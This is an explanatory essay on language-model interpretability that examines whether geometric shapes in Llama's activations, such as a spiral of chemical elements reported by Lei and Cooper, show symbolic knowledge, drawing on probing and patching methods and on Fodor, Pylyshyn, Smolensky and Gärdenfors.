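# Do geometric structures inside language models amount to symbolic knowledge, or only to stored facts?

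## Activations, manifolds and stored facts

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training sets billions of numbers inside it, which allow it to complete "The atomic number of aluminium is" with 13, but no one can find that fact by searching the file. Researchers can, however, inspect the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a particular text. When they plot the activations for related words, the points often form an ordered shape. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a circle for the months of the year and a smooth curve for historical years. *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) reports a spiral for the chemical elements and concludes from it that models hold symbolic knowledge "not as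 isolated facts, but as structured geometric manifolds". It is still an open question how much a shape can prove about the way a model stores what it has learned.

### One prompt, followed through a model

Lei and Cooper worked with Llama, Meta's family of open models. One of their prompts was "The atomic number of Al is", where Al is the symbol for aluminium. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, units of text that can be whole words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Here the tokens are roughly the six words. Llama 3 models have a fixed vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical description of the family. Every whole number below 1,000 has its own token, so the answer, 13, is a single token.

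The model next replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, each vector has 8,192 numbers. At this stage the vector for "is" would be the same in any sentence, so it contains nothing about aluminium. That changes as the vectors pass through the model's 80 layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so something about "atomic number" and "Al" can reach the position of "is". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers associate MLPs with retrieving facts.

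Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that for layer ℓ

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update.

The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus every update so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. An activation is the list of numbers in the stream for one token at one layer.

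After the last layer, the model turns the vector at "is" into a score for each of the 128,000 tokens. If it has the fact right, 13 gets a high score. Lei and Cooper took their activations from the last token of each prompt, the only position that can draw on the whole sentence, because attention in these models only reaches backwards. They used the first 50 elements and 11 phrasings of each statement, which makes 550 activations per layer for a single property such as atomic number. These form a table of 550 rows and 8,192 columns, which is too large to interpret by eye.

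### Reading activations and changing them

The usual first step is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. If points are spread along a tilted pencil in a room, each has three coordinates, but PCA finds the line of the pencil, and a point's position along that line is nearly enough to locate it. With activations, researchers keep two or three directions and plot the points along them.

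A two-dimensional plot of the data depends on which directions are chosen. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circles of weekdays and months in several models, usually in the second and third principal components, since the first mostly tracked the overall strength of the signal. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots such data in three dimensions and shows that the ring also rises and falls along a direction hidden in the two-dimensional plot.

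PCA looks for whatever varies most. A linear probe looks for one named property, such as atomic number, with the formula

ŷ = w·h + b.

That is, multiply each of the 8,192 numbers in the activation h by its own weight, add the results, add a constant b, and take the total as the prediction ŷ. A researcher fits the weights on some of the data and scores the predictions on the rest. The score is usually R², defined as

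R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value and ȳ the average of the true values. Suppose three test elements have atomic numbers 10, 20 and 30, and the probe predicts 12, 20 and 28. The squared errors add up to 8, the squared distances from the average to 200, and R² is 0.96. A probe that answered 20 every time would score 0, and a worse one would go below zero.

Scoring the probe on fresh data is essential because, with 8,192 weights and 550 examples, it can usually match the examples it was fitted on even when their labels are random. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend fitting the same probe to random labels as a control and reporting the gap between the two scores. They also stress that a good score shows that the information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it.

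To learn whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output responds. In patching, they replace all or part of it with another vector while the model runs. For example, one could run "The atomic number of Mg is", save the activation at "is" from some middle layer, and insert it at the same place while the model processes the aluminium prompt. If the answer changes from 13 to 12, magnesium's number, then the inserted vector carried information that the later layers use. A patch can also be more selective. Engels and colleagues patched only the position on the month circle, set the rest of the activation to its average, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

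Steering gradually moves an activation along a chosen direction or curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved activations from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday and found that the model's output probabilities shifted smoothly.

### What a manifold is

In this field, a manifold is a smooth, low-dimensional shape inside a high-dimensional space. One number specifies a position on a line, circle or spiral, and two specify a position on a sheet or the surface of a sphere. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a spherical manifold for the positions of stars and constellations in the night sky.

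The months show why the choice of shape matters. Number them from m = 1 for January to m = 12 for December. On a straight line, December and January sit at opposite ends, 11 steps apart, although one follows the other. Now place each month instead at the point

(cos 2πm/12, sin 2πm/12).

December is at (1, 0) on the circle, January at about (0.87, 0.50) and June at (−1, 0). The straight-line distance between two months k steps apart on the calendar is 2 sin(πk/12).

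| Pair of months | Distance on the line 1 to 12 | Distance on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | 1 | 0.52 |
| December and January | 11 | 0.52 |
| November and January | 10 | 1.00 |
| December and June | 6 | 2.00 |

On the circle, every pair of neighbouring months is equally close, including December and January, which is impossible for twelve different points on a straight line. Rotating the circle by 30 degrees also takes each month to the next, so "four months later" is a rotation of 120 degrees from any starting month.

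Modell and colleagues formalize the general idea by defining a concept as a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For years, the distance is |x − y|. For dates within a year, it is the smaller of |x − y| and 365 − |x − y|, which makes 31 December and 1 January neighbours. If activations match the values of the concept continuously and one to one, years must lie on an open curve and dates on a closed loop.

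The months give only twelve points, and a researcher draws the circle through them. Engels and colleagues observed that in most of their plots nothing lay between one month and the next. Bhalla and colleagues say in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the space between points using weekdays. They steered activations around the fitted ring in equal steps at an early layer of a Llama model. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states arranged in a ring. Steering at a late layer gave a smoother response. A ring of points is therefore good evidence of order, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday, but much weaker evidence that the positions between the points play any role in the computation.

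### A list of separate facts

A model could in principle store the elements as a list instead of a shape, much as a telephone directory pairs names with numbers. Each element would have an arbitrary vector and a link from that vector to its atomic number. The entry for aluminium, 13, would then carry no information about the entry for silicon, 14. Plotting the vectors would show no order either, because random vectors with thousands of dimensions are all nearly at right angles to one another. If each has length 1, every pair is about 1.41 apart.

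A model that only stored facts might still answer perfectly. Engels and colleagues asked models questions of the form "Four months from January is", for each of the twelve months and each interval from one to twelve, 144 questions in all. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got 143 right. A model could get that score with a list of 144 answers, or with a circle of months and a rule for turning it. Correct answers to familiar questions can't show which of these a model uses, which is a good reason to look at its activations. A missing entry would show the difference, because the twelfth month's place can be worked out from the other eleven on a circle but not from eleven entries in a list.

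### The claim in dispute

Lei and Cooper posed their question through hydrogen in an earlier preprint, *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (2025). Does a model store "the lightest element" and "atomic number 1" independently, or do the two influence each other? By the time of the published paper they had an answer. Its abstract says that the findings "suggest" that symbolic knowledge takes the form of structured manifolds which intertwine meaning across layers; its conclusion uses the firmer word "demonstrate". The sentence runs together three statements that call for different evidence:

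1. **The activations are structured.** The positions of the elements reflect relations among the elements, such as their order by atomic number and their chemical families.
2. **The structure spans layers.** Related properties overlap in the activations, and this organisation extends and changes through the depth of the model.
3. **The result is symbolic knowledge and not isolated facts.** The structure is a form of knowledge about the elements, over and above a store of separate entries.

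PCA, probes and patching provide direct evidence about the claim of structure, and comparing activations at different depths provides evidence about the claim about layers. The claim of symbolic knowledge is harder to assess, partly because "symbolic" may describe either the subject matter or the format in which the model holds it. It also does not follow from the other two claims. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle of months in simple word-embedding models, which have no stack of layers and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. An orderly arrangement can therefore arise in a system that does no reasoning about months.

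Lei and Cooper argue that a model storing only isolated facts would need constant retraining for each new task and would amount to many small models in one. If a model organises what it learns, it may be able to infer properties that no text has stated, which is what a chemist asking about an unfamiliar material would want.

Researchers can test whether a model stores related facts separately or in a shared structure by changing one fact and then asking the model about the others. Suppose a model gives the atomic number of tin as 51, when it is 50, and an engineer corrects that answer. Other facts depend on the same number, such as that a tin atom has 50 protons and that tin comes directly before antimony in the periodic table. If the model stores each fact separately, the engineer would have to find and correct every error, but if the facts all depend on a single position in a shared structure,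 one correction could fix the rest.

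## The periodic table study behind the claim

In their main experiment, Lei and Cooper hid one chemical element at a time and tried to reconstruct it from the rest. For magnesium, for example, they calculated an activation from its place in the periodic table and the activations of 49 other elements. They inserted this activation into Llama 3.1 70B while it processed a prompt that named no element, then checked whether the model answered 12, magnesium's atomic number. The method worked best when they described each element's place as a point on a three-dimensional spiral. Lei and Cooper did not correct a fact and trace the consequences.

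They had already reported the spiral in a February 2025 preprint, but its abstract did not mention symbolic knowledge or isolated facts. Both phrases appear in the abstract of the article published in the journal *Digital Discovery* that October, and in the same words in *Do Llamas See the Periodic Table in 3D?*, the version for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The journal article has more probing experiments than the preprint, but its main patching result is the same.

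### The table as a spiral

A periodic table lists the elements by atomic number, which is the number of protons in the nucleus. Its rows are called periods and its 18 columns are called groups. Elements in the same group behave alike in chemical reactions. For example, magnesium and calcium are both in group 2, although they are eight places apart in the list. Because properties recur in this way, some authors have drawn the table as a spiral, which needs no line breaks and puts related elements on the same spoke. Lei and Cooper cite such drawings, in two and three dimensions, as their reason for looking for a spiral in Llama.

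Lei and Cooper first looked at the activations with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close. At layer 50 of 80, the eleven phrasings for each element formed a tight cluster, and clusters of chemically similar elements lay near one another, although the prompts were only about atomic numbers. The groups seemed to follow a cycle. A t-SNE plot changes with its settings and starting point, and they offer theirs only as a source of hypotheses. The spiral they show is a plot of the model's answers after patching, in coordinates they chose beforehand, and they do not report one in the t-SNE plot.

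To get those coordinates they gave each group an angle,

θ = 2πg/18,

where g is the group number, so that each group is 20 degrees further round than the last. With r for the atomic number, the element's point is (r cos θ, r sin θ, r).

| Element | Atomic number | Group | Angle | Point on the spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | 12 | 2 | 40° | (9.2, 7.7, 12) |
| Aluminium | 13 | 13 | 260° | (−2.3, −12.8, 13) |
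| Calcium | 20 | 2 | 40° | (15.3, 12.9, 20) |

Magnesium and calcium lie 11.3 apart, in the same direction from the axis, with calcium further out and higher up. Aluminium follows magnesium in the list but lies 23.5 away from it, on the far side of the spiral. In a second version, (cos θ, sin θ, r), the spiral keeps the same width all the way up.

The turns are uneven. Periods 2 and 3 have no elements in groups 3 to 12, so the path jumps 220 degrees between magnesium and aluminium. Lei and Cooper call the shape an 18-period spiral and explain in a footnote that the first three periods fill only 2, 8 and 8 of the 18 sectors. Their sample stops at tin, element 50, so period 4 is the only complete turn in the data.

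### Rebuilding a hidden element

For each element Lei and Cooper took the activation at the last token and used PCA to reduce its 8,192 numbers to 30. They then fitted a linear map from those 30 numbers to the coordinates of the spiral, by choosing the weights W and constants b that minimise

Σ ‖W·P(hᵢ) + b − fᵢ‖².

Here P(hᵢ) is the reduced activation of element i, fᵢ is its point on the spiral, and the sum runs over every element except the hidden one. So far the method is an ordinary linear probe with three outputs instead of one.

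The next step runs the probe backwards. Let h̄ be the average of the 49 reduced activations. The probe reads that average as

z = W·h̄ + b,

and a least-squares fit always makes z equal to the average of the 49 points on the spiral. With magnesium hidden, the average height is 25.8. Magnesium belongs at height 12, so the reading has to come down by 13.8, with matching shifts in the other two coordinates. Many different changes to the 30 numbers would produce those shifts. The pseudo-inverse of W, written W⁺, gives the smallest one, and the rebuilt activation is

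ĥ₀ = P⁻¹( h̄ + W⁺(f₀ − z) ),

where f₀ is magnesium's point and P⁻¹ turns the 30 numbers back into 8,192.

The probe returns exactly f₀ for this rebuilt activation, but it would do the same for a line, a grid or any other shape, so this result does not favor the spiral. The evidence comes from how the rest of the model responds. Lei and Cooper used the prompt "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element" and replaced the activation at its last word, "element", at layer 20. The remaining 60 layers then turned the new vector into an answer.

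Stretching or slanting the spiral would not change the patch, because W adjusts to cancel the effect. The distances of 11.3 and 23.5 are therefore features of the drawing and don't affect the test. The test can compare how useful different functions of an element's atomic number, group and period are as coordinates.

Lei and Cooper chose layer 20 after patching the widening spiral into layers throughout the model. The error fell through the early layers and levelled off by layer 20. It rose sharply beyond layer 30, as the model began to answer with tokens that were not numbers. Lei and Cooper suggest that by then the activations at other positions had already determined what the model would write. Because they used the widening spiral to choose the layer, that shape has a small advantage over others that might have done better at a different layer.

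### Ten sets of coordinates

The preprint's appendix lists ten conditions. Seven describe the elements correctly in different coordinates, where p is the period. Two scramble part of the description, and one replaces the elements with the numbers 1 to 50, using the prompt "In numbers, the Arabic numeral for number". The main measure is the share of answers within 2 of the right atomic number.

| Coordinates | Description | Within 2 | R² | Correlation |
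|---|---|---|---|---|
| (r cos θ, r sin θ, r) | widening spiral | 72% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| (cos θ, sin θ, r) | spiral of constant width | 70% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| (r cos θ, r sin θ, p) | widening spiral, period as height | 62% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| (cos θ, sin θ, p) | stack of rings, one for each period | 60% | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| (r, g, p) | grid | 48% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| (r cos θ, r sin θ) | flat spiral | 40% | −0.14 | 0.15 |
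| r | line | 38% | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| (cos θ, sin θ, r) | spiral with shuffled angles | 20% | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| r | line with shuffled numbers | 10% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| (r cos θ, r sin θ, r) | widening spiral, plain numbers | 48% | −0.49 | 0.72 |

The text of both versions reports over 70% for the two spirals, but the table lists the narrower one at exactly 70%.

With atomic number alone, 19 of the 50 answers (38%) fell within range, compared with 36 (72%) for the widening spiral. Assuming the answers are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are 26% to 52% for the line and 58% to 83% for the spiral. The difference of 17 elements is too large to be explained by chance. The spiral also got 12 more elements within range than the grid, although both have three coordinates and the grid includes the atomic number, the group and the period. Treating the group as an angle instead of a number from 1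 to 18 evidently helped.

The spiral's margin over some other curved shapes is much smaller. The widening spiral gets only five fewer elements right when its height is the period instead of r, and a stack of rings does almost as well. With 50 elements, these differences could be due to chance, so the data favour a circular arrangement of groups but don't establish that it is a spiral.

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, set a stricter standard for such comparisons. They fit a projection W for each candidate shape and measure, on activations left out of the fit, how far the projected distances depart from the distances dᵢⱼ that the shape requires:

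S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ².

They repeat this over many splits of the data and prefer a shape only if its average score is the best and differs significantly from that of every other shape. They warn that the scores for different shapes are often close. For dates of birth, the circle came first in all three of their main models. Nobody appears to have applied this procedure to the elements.

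### How close counts as correct

The line beats both spirals on R² and correlation, so which shape does best depends on the measure. If R² covers all 50 answers, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 4.9 places for the line and 6.2 for the widening spiral. By the same measure, the 14 answers that the spiral got wrong must then have been off by between 11 and 12 places, against about 6 for the 31 that the line got wrong. The line's answers are usually near the correct position but not exact, while the spiral's tend to be either close or far off. Some of the large misses may be jumps to the same group in another period, which would be 8 or 18 places away, but we can't tell from the averages.

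Lei and Cooper prefer the tolerance of 2 because of how the model's number vectors are spaced. They calculated the final-layer vectors that would make the model print each number from 1 to 50, and compared the distances between them. Nearby numbers generally had nearby vectors, but the order broke down over longer gaps. The vector for 10, for example, was closer to the one for 40 than to the one for 21. Measured by these distances, an answer that is 30 too high need not be worse than one that is 11 too high. This is a fair argument against relying on R², which penalizes the larger error about seven times as heavily. It does not explain why an answer that is off by 2 should count as right, and the appendix does not report how often answers were exact.

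For aluminium, the tolerance accepts any atomic number from 11 to 15, which covers sodium, magnesium, aluminium, silicon and phosphorus. These elements belong to five different groups. The angle was supposed to add the group to the description, but an answer can pass with the wrong group. A model that printed only ten numbers (3, 8, 13 and so on up to 48) could score 100%.

Someone could also do fairly well knowing very little chemistry. If they knew only which period an element was in, and always guessed the same number from the middle of that period, they would be within 2 of the right number for both elements of period 1 and for five elements in each of the other four periods. That makes 22 of 50, or 44%, which is more than the model scored with the line. The spirals score clearly higher than 44%, and the stack of rings, at 60%, gets eight more elements than this guesser.

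### Forty-nine points and thirty dimensions

For each coordinate, the fit estimates 30 weights and a constant from 49 elements. Even random labels would produce an average R² of 30/48, about 0.63, on the elements used for fitting. More prompts would not help much, because the activations from eleven phrasings of "The atomic number of Al is" sit in one tight cluster and contain little new information about how aluminium differs from silicon.

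This is why it matters that Lei and Cooper left out the element they were rebuilding. An overfitted map would tend to put the hidden element in the wrong place and produce a wrong answer, so overfitting can't explain the success of the spirals. The shuffled conditions also count against overfitting. When Lei and Cooper shuffled the atomic numbers, the score fell to 10%, which is what random guessing between 1 and 50 would achieve.

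Overfitting may, however, explain some of the failures. A related weakness is that the directions a probe uses to read a property can differ from those in which the activation changes with the property. An activation might, for example, have only two numbers, the first equal to the atomic number plus some noise from the wording, and the second equal to the noise alone. A probe would recover the atomic number by subtracting the second from the first. To raise the reading by 10, the pseudo-inverse would add 5 to the first number and subtract 5 from the second. For a real element ten places further on, the first number would be 10 higher and the second unchanged. Both vectors give the right reading, but the patch also changes the noise, which may affect later layers.

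*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), a study of how three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers, avoids this problem by fitting in the opposite direction, predicting the activation from coordinates on a helix. The study also compares all combinations of the candidate periods to guard against overfitting. The line might have scored better than 38% if Lei and Cooper had fitted their map in this direction. A low score in their table is therefore weaker evidence against a shape than a high score is for it.

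### The answer among the coordinates

In both spirals, one of the three coordinates is the atomic number, which is also what the model has to produce. To reconstruct magnesium, the researchers supply its atomic number, 12, so the model has not worked out a missing entry of the periodic table from its neighbours.

The experiment's success shows that the activations for 49 elements determine a direction along which the fiftieth can be placed, and that the later layers can convert a position along that direction into roughly the right numeral. It is good evidence that the activations at layer 20 are not arbitrary vectors, one for each element. If they were, the other 49 would have given no information about where magnesium belonged.

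It gives much weaker evidence against the idea that the model stores separate facts, because the answers to those facts can be numbers, which have an order of their own. Suppose Llama retrieves aluminium's atomic number, 13, through an arbitrary link, and has a general code for numbers in which 12, 13 and 14 lie side by side. Once it has retrieved the numbers, the activations for magnesium, aluminium and silicon will line up too, even if the model has stored no relation among the three elements.

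Models do have such codes. Lei and Cooper themselves say that *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found spiral-like structures that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator inside a neural network* reports that, to find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 to February, using circular codes for the numbers. If a model can convert a month into a number code, it can do the same with an element. At layer 20, the correct numeral does not yet rank high among the model's possible outputs. That happens only in much later layers, but a code for the number could be present well before then.

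Lei and Cooper included the condition with plain numbers to rule this explanation out. They reason that if the spiral came from numbers alone, it should work as well without the elements. Without them, the share of patches that worked dropped from 72% to 48%. They call this poor performance and conclude that the geometry reflects knowledge of the real world. But 48% is the same as the grid's score and ten points above the line's, and both of those used elements.

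The drop is hard to interpret without another run that uses plain numbers with only the coordinate r. If that run also scored lower than the same run with elements, the number prompt would be harder to patch. If it scored above 48%, the chemical angles would be interfering, as expected when 12 and 20 share an angle for reasons irrelevant to arithmetic.

The study lacks a second control, which concerns the elements. A line can convey a number's approximate size, but a code that repeats every ten numbers needs more coordinates to get the last digit right. The angle θ changes quickly along the list of elements, so it might help the patch specify the number more precisely, regardless of its chemical meaning. The shuffled angles don't rule this out. They scored 20%, well below the line, because two meaningless coordinates pushed the activation in unhelpful directions. A better comparison would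 replace θ with 2πr/10, an angle that fits the repeating number code but has no chemical meaning. If θ still scored higher, the case for knowledge of the table would be much stronger.

The stack of rings is the best evidence in the table against a pure number code. Its coordinates are the angle of the group and the number of the period, and don't include the atomic number. Group and period together identify every element from hydrogen to tin, but converting them to an atomic number requires some knowledge of how many elements each period contains. The model came within 2 of the correct atomic number for 30 of the 50 elements. Somewhere between the fitted map and the last layer, positions in the periodic table became approximate atomic numbers, which would be surprising if the activations didn't reflect the table's organisation at all. The flat spiral shows that giving the atomic number, r,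 explicitly also helps. The spiral includes r only as a distance from the centre, which a linear map can't read off directly, and adding r as a separate coordinate raises the score from 40% to 72%.

Every score in the table is for the same question, which asks for the element's atomic number. If a patch recreated magnesium, the model should also be able to name its symbol or say that it is a metal, but it might fail at both if the patch had only written "12" in the model's number code. Asking those questions after the same patch would be a far better test than trying another shape for whether the patch recreated the element or only its number.

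### Fifty familiar elements

The sample runs from hydrogen to tin because, in early trials, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters sometimes got facts about heavier elements wrong. Lei and Cooper wanted to study knowledge that the models reliably had, and errors would have made the results less clear. Limiting the sample this way is sensible for a study of the shape of known facts.

Stopping at 50 elements removes the cases that would best show whether the model uses a shared structure or separate entries. As with the missing month, the two kinds of storage should differ most for an element that the model has rarely seen. The researchers stopped at 50 because of mistakes about heavy elements, but those mistakes might have been worth analysing. An answer one group or one period off would suggest a position in a structure, while unrelated numbers would suggest a faulty list.

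The study stops at tin, so it also leaves out period 6, which would be the hardest test of the spiral. That period includes the lanthanides, a run of metals that most tables print in a separate strip below the main 18 columns. A formula that gives each group one angle has no obvious place for them. The conclusion about an 18-part cycle rests mostly on the 32 elements the study covers in periods 4 and 5, because the first 18 elements occupy only eight of the groups.

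Lei and Cooper acknowledge that their prompts cover only chemical elements and that testing shapes chosen in advance may oversimplify what the model does. The second limit applies directly to the table of results, which ranks only the seven descriptions the researchers thought of. The activations may follow a different description that they didn't test.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication or a detailed critique of the spiral, but other researchers have begun to cite it as an established result. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026), which compares activations with human perception, mentions the spiral in its introduction alongside the circles for weekdays and months.

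*Element2Vec* (2025) uses a language model to turn each element's Wikipedia page into a vector, and finds that the vectors recover periodic trends and help to classify the elements. This makes it more plausible that text about elements contains enough information to arrange them chemically. But a Wikipedia page describes an element's properties at length, whereas Lei and Cooper's prompts contained little more than a symbol, so the result isn't direct evidence about what Llama stores or whether a spiral is the right description.

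The study would be easy to replicate because Llama 3.1 70B is an open model and Lei and Cooper have released their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The two missing number controls would need only new coordinates and one more run of an existing prompt, and the questions about magnesium's symbol only a new ending to the prompt.

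## What would make stored structure symbolic knowledge

Suppose someone ran the missing controls and they all supported Lei and Cooper, showing that Llama's activations at layer 20 clearly reflect the groups and periods of the periodic table. Whether those activations amount to symbolic knowledge would still depend on what "symbolic" means.

"Symbolic" may describe the subject matter of knowledge or its form. Chemists write elements, atomic numbers and groups as symbols, so a model's knowledge of them has a symbolic subject, whatever format the model uses. A system with symbolic form has reusable parts and rules for combining them, as English has words and a grammar. Knowledge can have a symbolic subject without a symbolic form, much as the height of the mercury in a thermometer represents a temperature that we write in numbers.

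Lei and Cooper's claim is plausible if "symbolic" describes the subject matter of the knowledge. Their prompts and the model's answers consist of element names and numbers, and the patching experiment gives fair evidence that the activations in between have some order. If "symbolic" describes the form of the knowledge, the claim is much stronger, and finding a spiral does little to support it. A curve that arranges the elements by mass can place magnesium, with an atomic mass of 24.3, before calcium, with 40.1. A chemistry teacher can also say that calcium is not lighter than magnesium, or ask a class to suppose that it were. It is hard to see how anything on the curve could express "not" or "suppose".

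### Parts and rules

Fodor and Pylyshyn gave a standard account of symbolic form in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were arguing against connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with networks of simple linked units, from which today's language models descend. The "classical" systems they defended meet two conditions. First, complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the parts mean and how they fit together. Second, the system's operations respond to how the parts are arranged. For example, a classical machine might have a rule that turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into P. The rule works on "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)" as well as on "A and B" because it depends only on form.

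Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that human thought works this way rests mainly on what they call systematicity. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each phrase is a separate entry. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by proposing that the two sentences in each pair consist of the same parts in the same pattern.

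Vocabulary is different, as they point out, because a person can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer". A person can likewise learn one atomic number without learning the next. A database could therefore store every atomic number as an isolated fact and still be systematic, provided it could combine any element with any other in a statement. A model could also hold the elements on a spiral and be unable to form statements about them. Symbolic knowledge and isolated facts are therefore not opposites, although Lei and Cooper contrast them.

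Fodor and Pylyshyn also warn against reading too much into labels. A unit in a network diagram might be labelled "A&B". The label has parts, but the unit doesn't, and the network would run the same way if the unit had a different label. Likewise, when a plot of activations has "Mg" and "Ca" printed beside the points, the researchers added those symbols, and the points would form the same shape without them.

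Treating features as parts is a similar mistake. A network might represent a cup with a set of features that includes "has a handle", but that feature isn't part of the concept the way "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". Lei and Cooper found that Llama's middle layers superimpose a chemical element's related properties, so a probe can read the element's group in the periodic table from the activations for a prompt that mentions only its atomic number. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, such an activation is a set of features rather than a structure with parts.

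Bundles of features don't record which item goes with which. For example, a network might represent "magnesium is lighter than calcium, and lithium is lighter than sodium" with the features magnesium-lighter, calcium-heavier, lithium-lighter and sodium-heavier. The same four features fit "magnesium is lighter than sodium, and lithium is lighter than calcium", which is false because sodium, with a mass of 23.0, is lighter than magnesium. A network could avoid the confusion by having a separate feature for every ordered pair, which for 50 elements means 2,450 features. But it would need about six million more to represent statements of the form "if A is lighter than B, then C is lighter than D".

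### Binding items to roles

The connectionist Paul Smolensky showed how a network could keep track of roles without a separate feature for every combination of item and role. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1988) represents each item and each role as a vector, multiplies every number in an item's vector by every number in its role's vector, and adds up the results for all the item-role pairs. The multiplication is called a tensor product and written ⊗.

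A small example has magnesium as (1, 2), calcium as (4, 1), the role "lighter" as (1, 1) and the role "heavier" as (1, −1). Then

magnesium ⊗ lighter = (1, 1, 2, 2)

calcium ⊗ heavier = (4, −4, 1, −1)

and their sum, (5, −3, 3, 1), represents "magnesium is lighter than calcium". Swapping the roles gives a different vector, whereas simply adding the two items does not.

| Statement | Items added | Items bound to roles, then added |
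|---|---|---|
| Magnesium is lighter than calcium | (5, 3) | (5, −3, 3, 1) |
| Calcium is lighter than magnesium | (5, 3) | (5, 3, 3, −1) |

A network can also recover the elements from the sum. To find the lighter element in the first statement, it splits the vector into the pairs (5, −3) and (3, 1). For each pair, it multiplies the entries by those of the role vector (1, 1), adds the products, and divides by 2, the squared length of the role vector. The result is (1, 2), magnesium. The same steps with the role vector for "heavier" give (4, 1), calcium.

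Smolensky showed that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Interference between bindings grows gradually as a structure fills more roles. The main drawback is the length of the bindings. Binding an 8,192-number item to an 8,192-number role would take 67 million numbers, far more than fit in Llama's residual stream. An item of 128 numbers and a role of 64 would fit exactly, but putting one statement inside another, as in "suppose that calcium is lighter than magnesium", can multiply the length again.

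Jerry Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this was not real constituent structure. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes their condition that a classical constituent must be present whenever the whole is. The vector (5, −3, 3, 1) contains neither (1, 2) nor (4, 1), so in their view nothing in the network can respond to magnesium as a part. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, describes another of their objections. An engineer could wire a network so that it can represent "a is related to b" only if it can also represent "b is related to a". But the engineer could just as easily make the first ability depend on representing *The Last of the Mohicans*. On this argument, networks can be systematic, but being a network does not guarantee it. Fodor (1997), still unconvinced, compares Smolensky's account to the offer of a free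 lunch in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*.

Guarini answers that a network built to bind and add is systematic by design, even if networks in general are not. Aydede thinks both sides attach too much importance to whether the parts are literally present. In his view, a network that satisfies Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions in some other way has symbolic form and is a new kind of classical system.

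The objection about missing parts seems weak when applied to language models. Magnesium's numbers do not appear in the sum, but one multiplication recovers them, and a later layer could perform that multiplication. The objection about wiring is more serious. Nobody designed Llama to bind elements to roles, and its architecture doesn't guarantee that training will produce binding, so researchers have to look for it in each trained model. Finding a spiral doesn't show whether a model has binding, because the spiral provides only the item vectors. Those vectors could also serve as the parts of statements, in which case the model would have both a geometric arrangement of elements and a symbolic format for statements about them.

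### Regions of a space

Geometry can represent properties as well as individual items. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a level of description between symbols and the activity of a neural network. At this level, an item is a point in a space whose dimensions are qualities, such as hue and brightness for colours. A natural property is a convex region of the space, so the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

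Convexity gives one reason to prefer a spiral to a line. On a line of atomic numbers, members of other chemical families lie between magnesium and calcium, but on the widening spiral all of group 2 lies on one straight spoke, so the family is convex. However, the space also includes positions that chemistry rules out. The point halfway between magnesium and calcium would be a group 2 element with atomic number 16, which cannot exist because the element with 16 protons is sulphur, in group 16.

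Regions also make it easier to represent "not". A point on the curve gives calcium one particular mass, whereas the region from 24.3 upwards corresponds exactly to "not lighter than magnesium", without specifying the mass any further. But an activation is a single point, so to represent only the weaker statement, a model would need a code for "calcium, somewhere in this region", which again binds an item to a role. Gärdenfors saw the geometric level as a complement to symbols.

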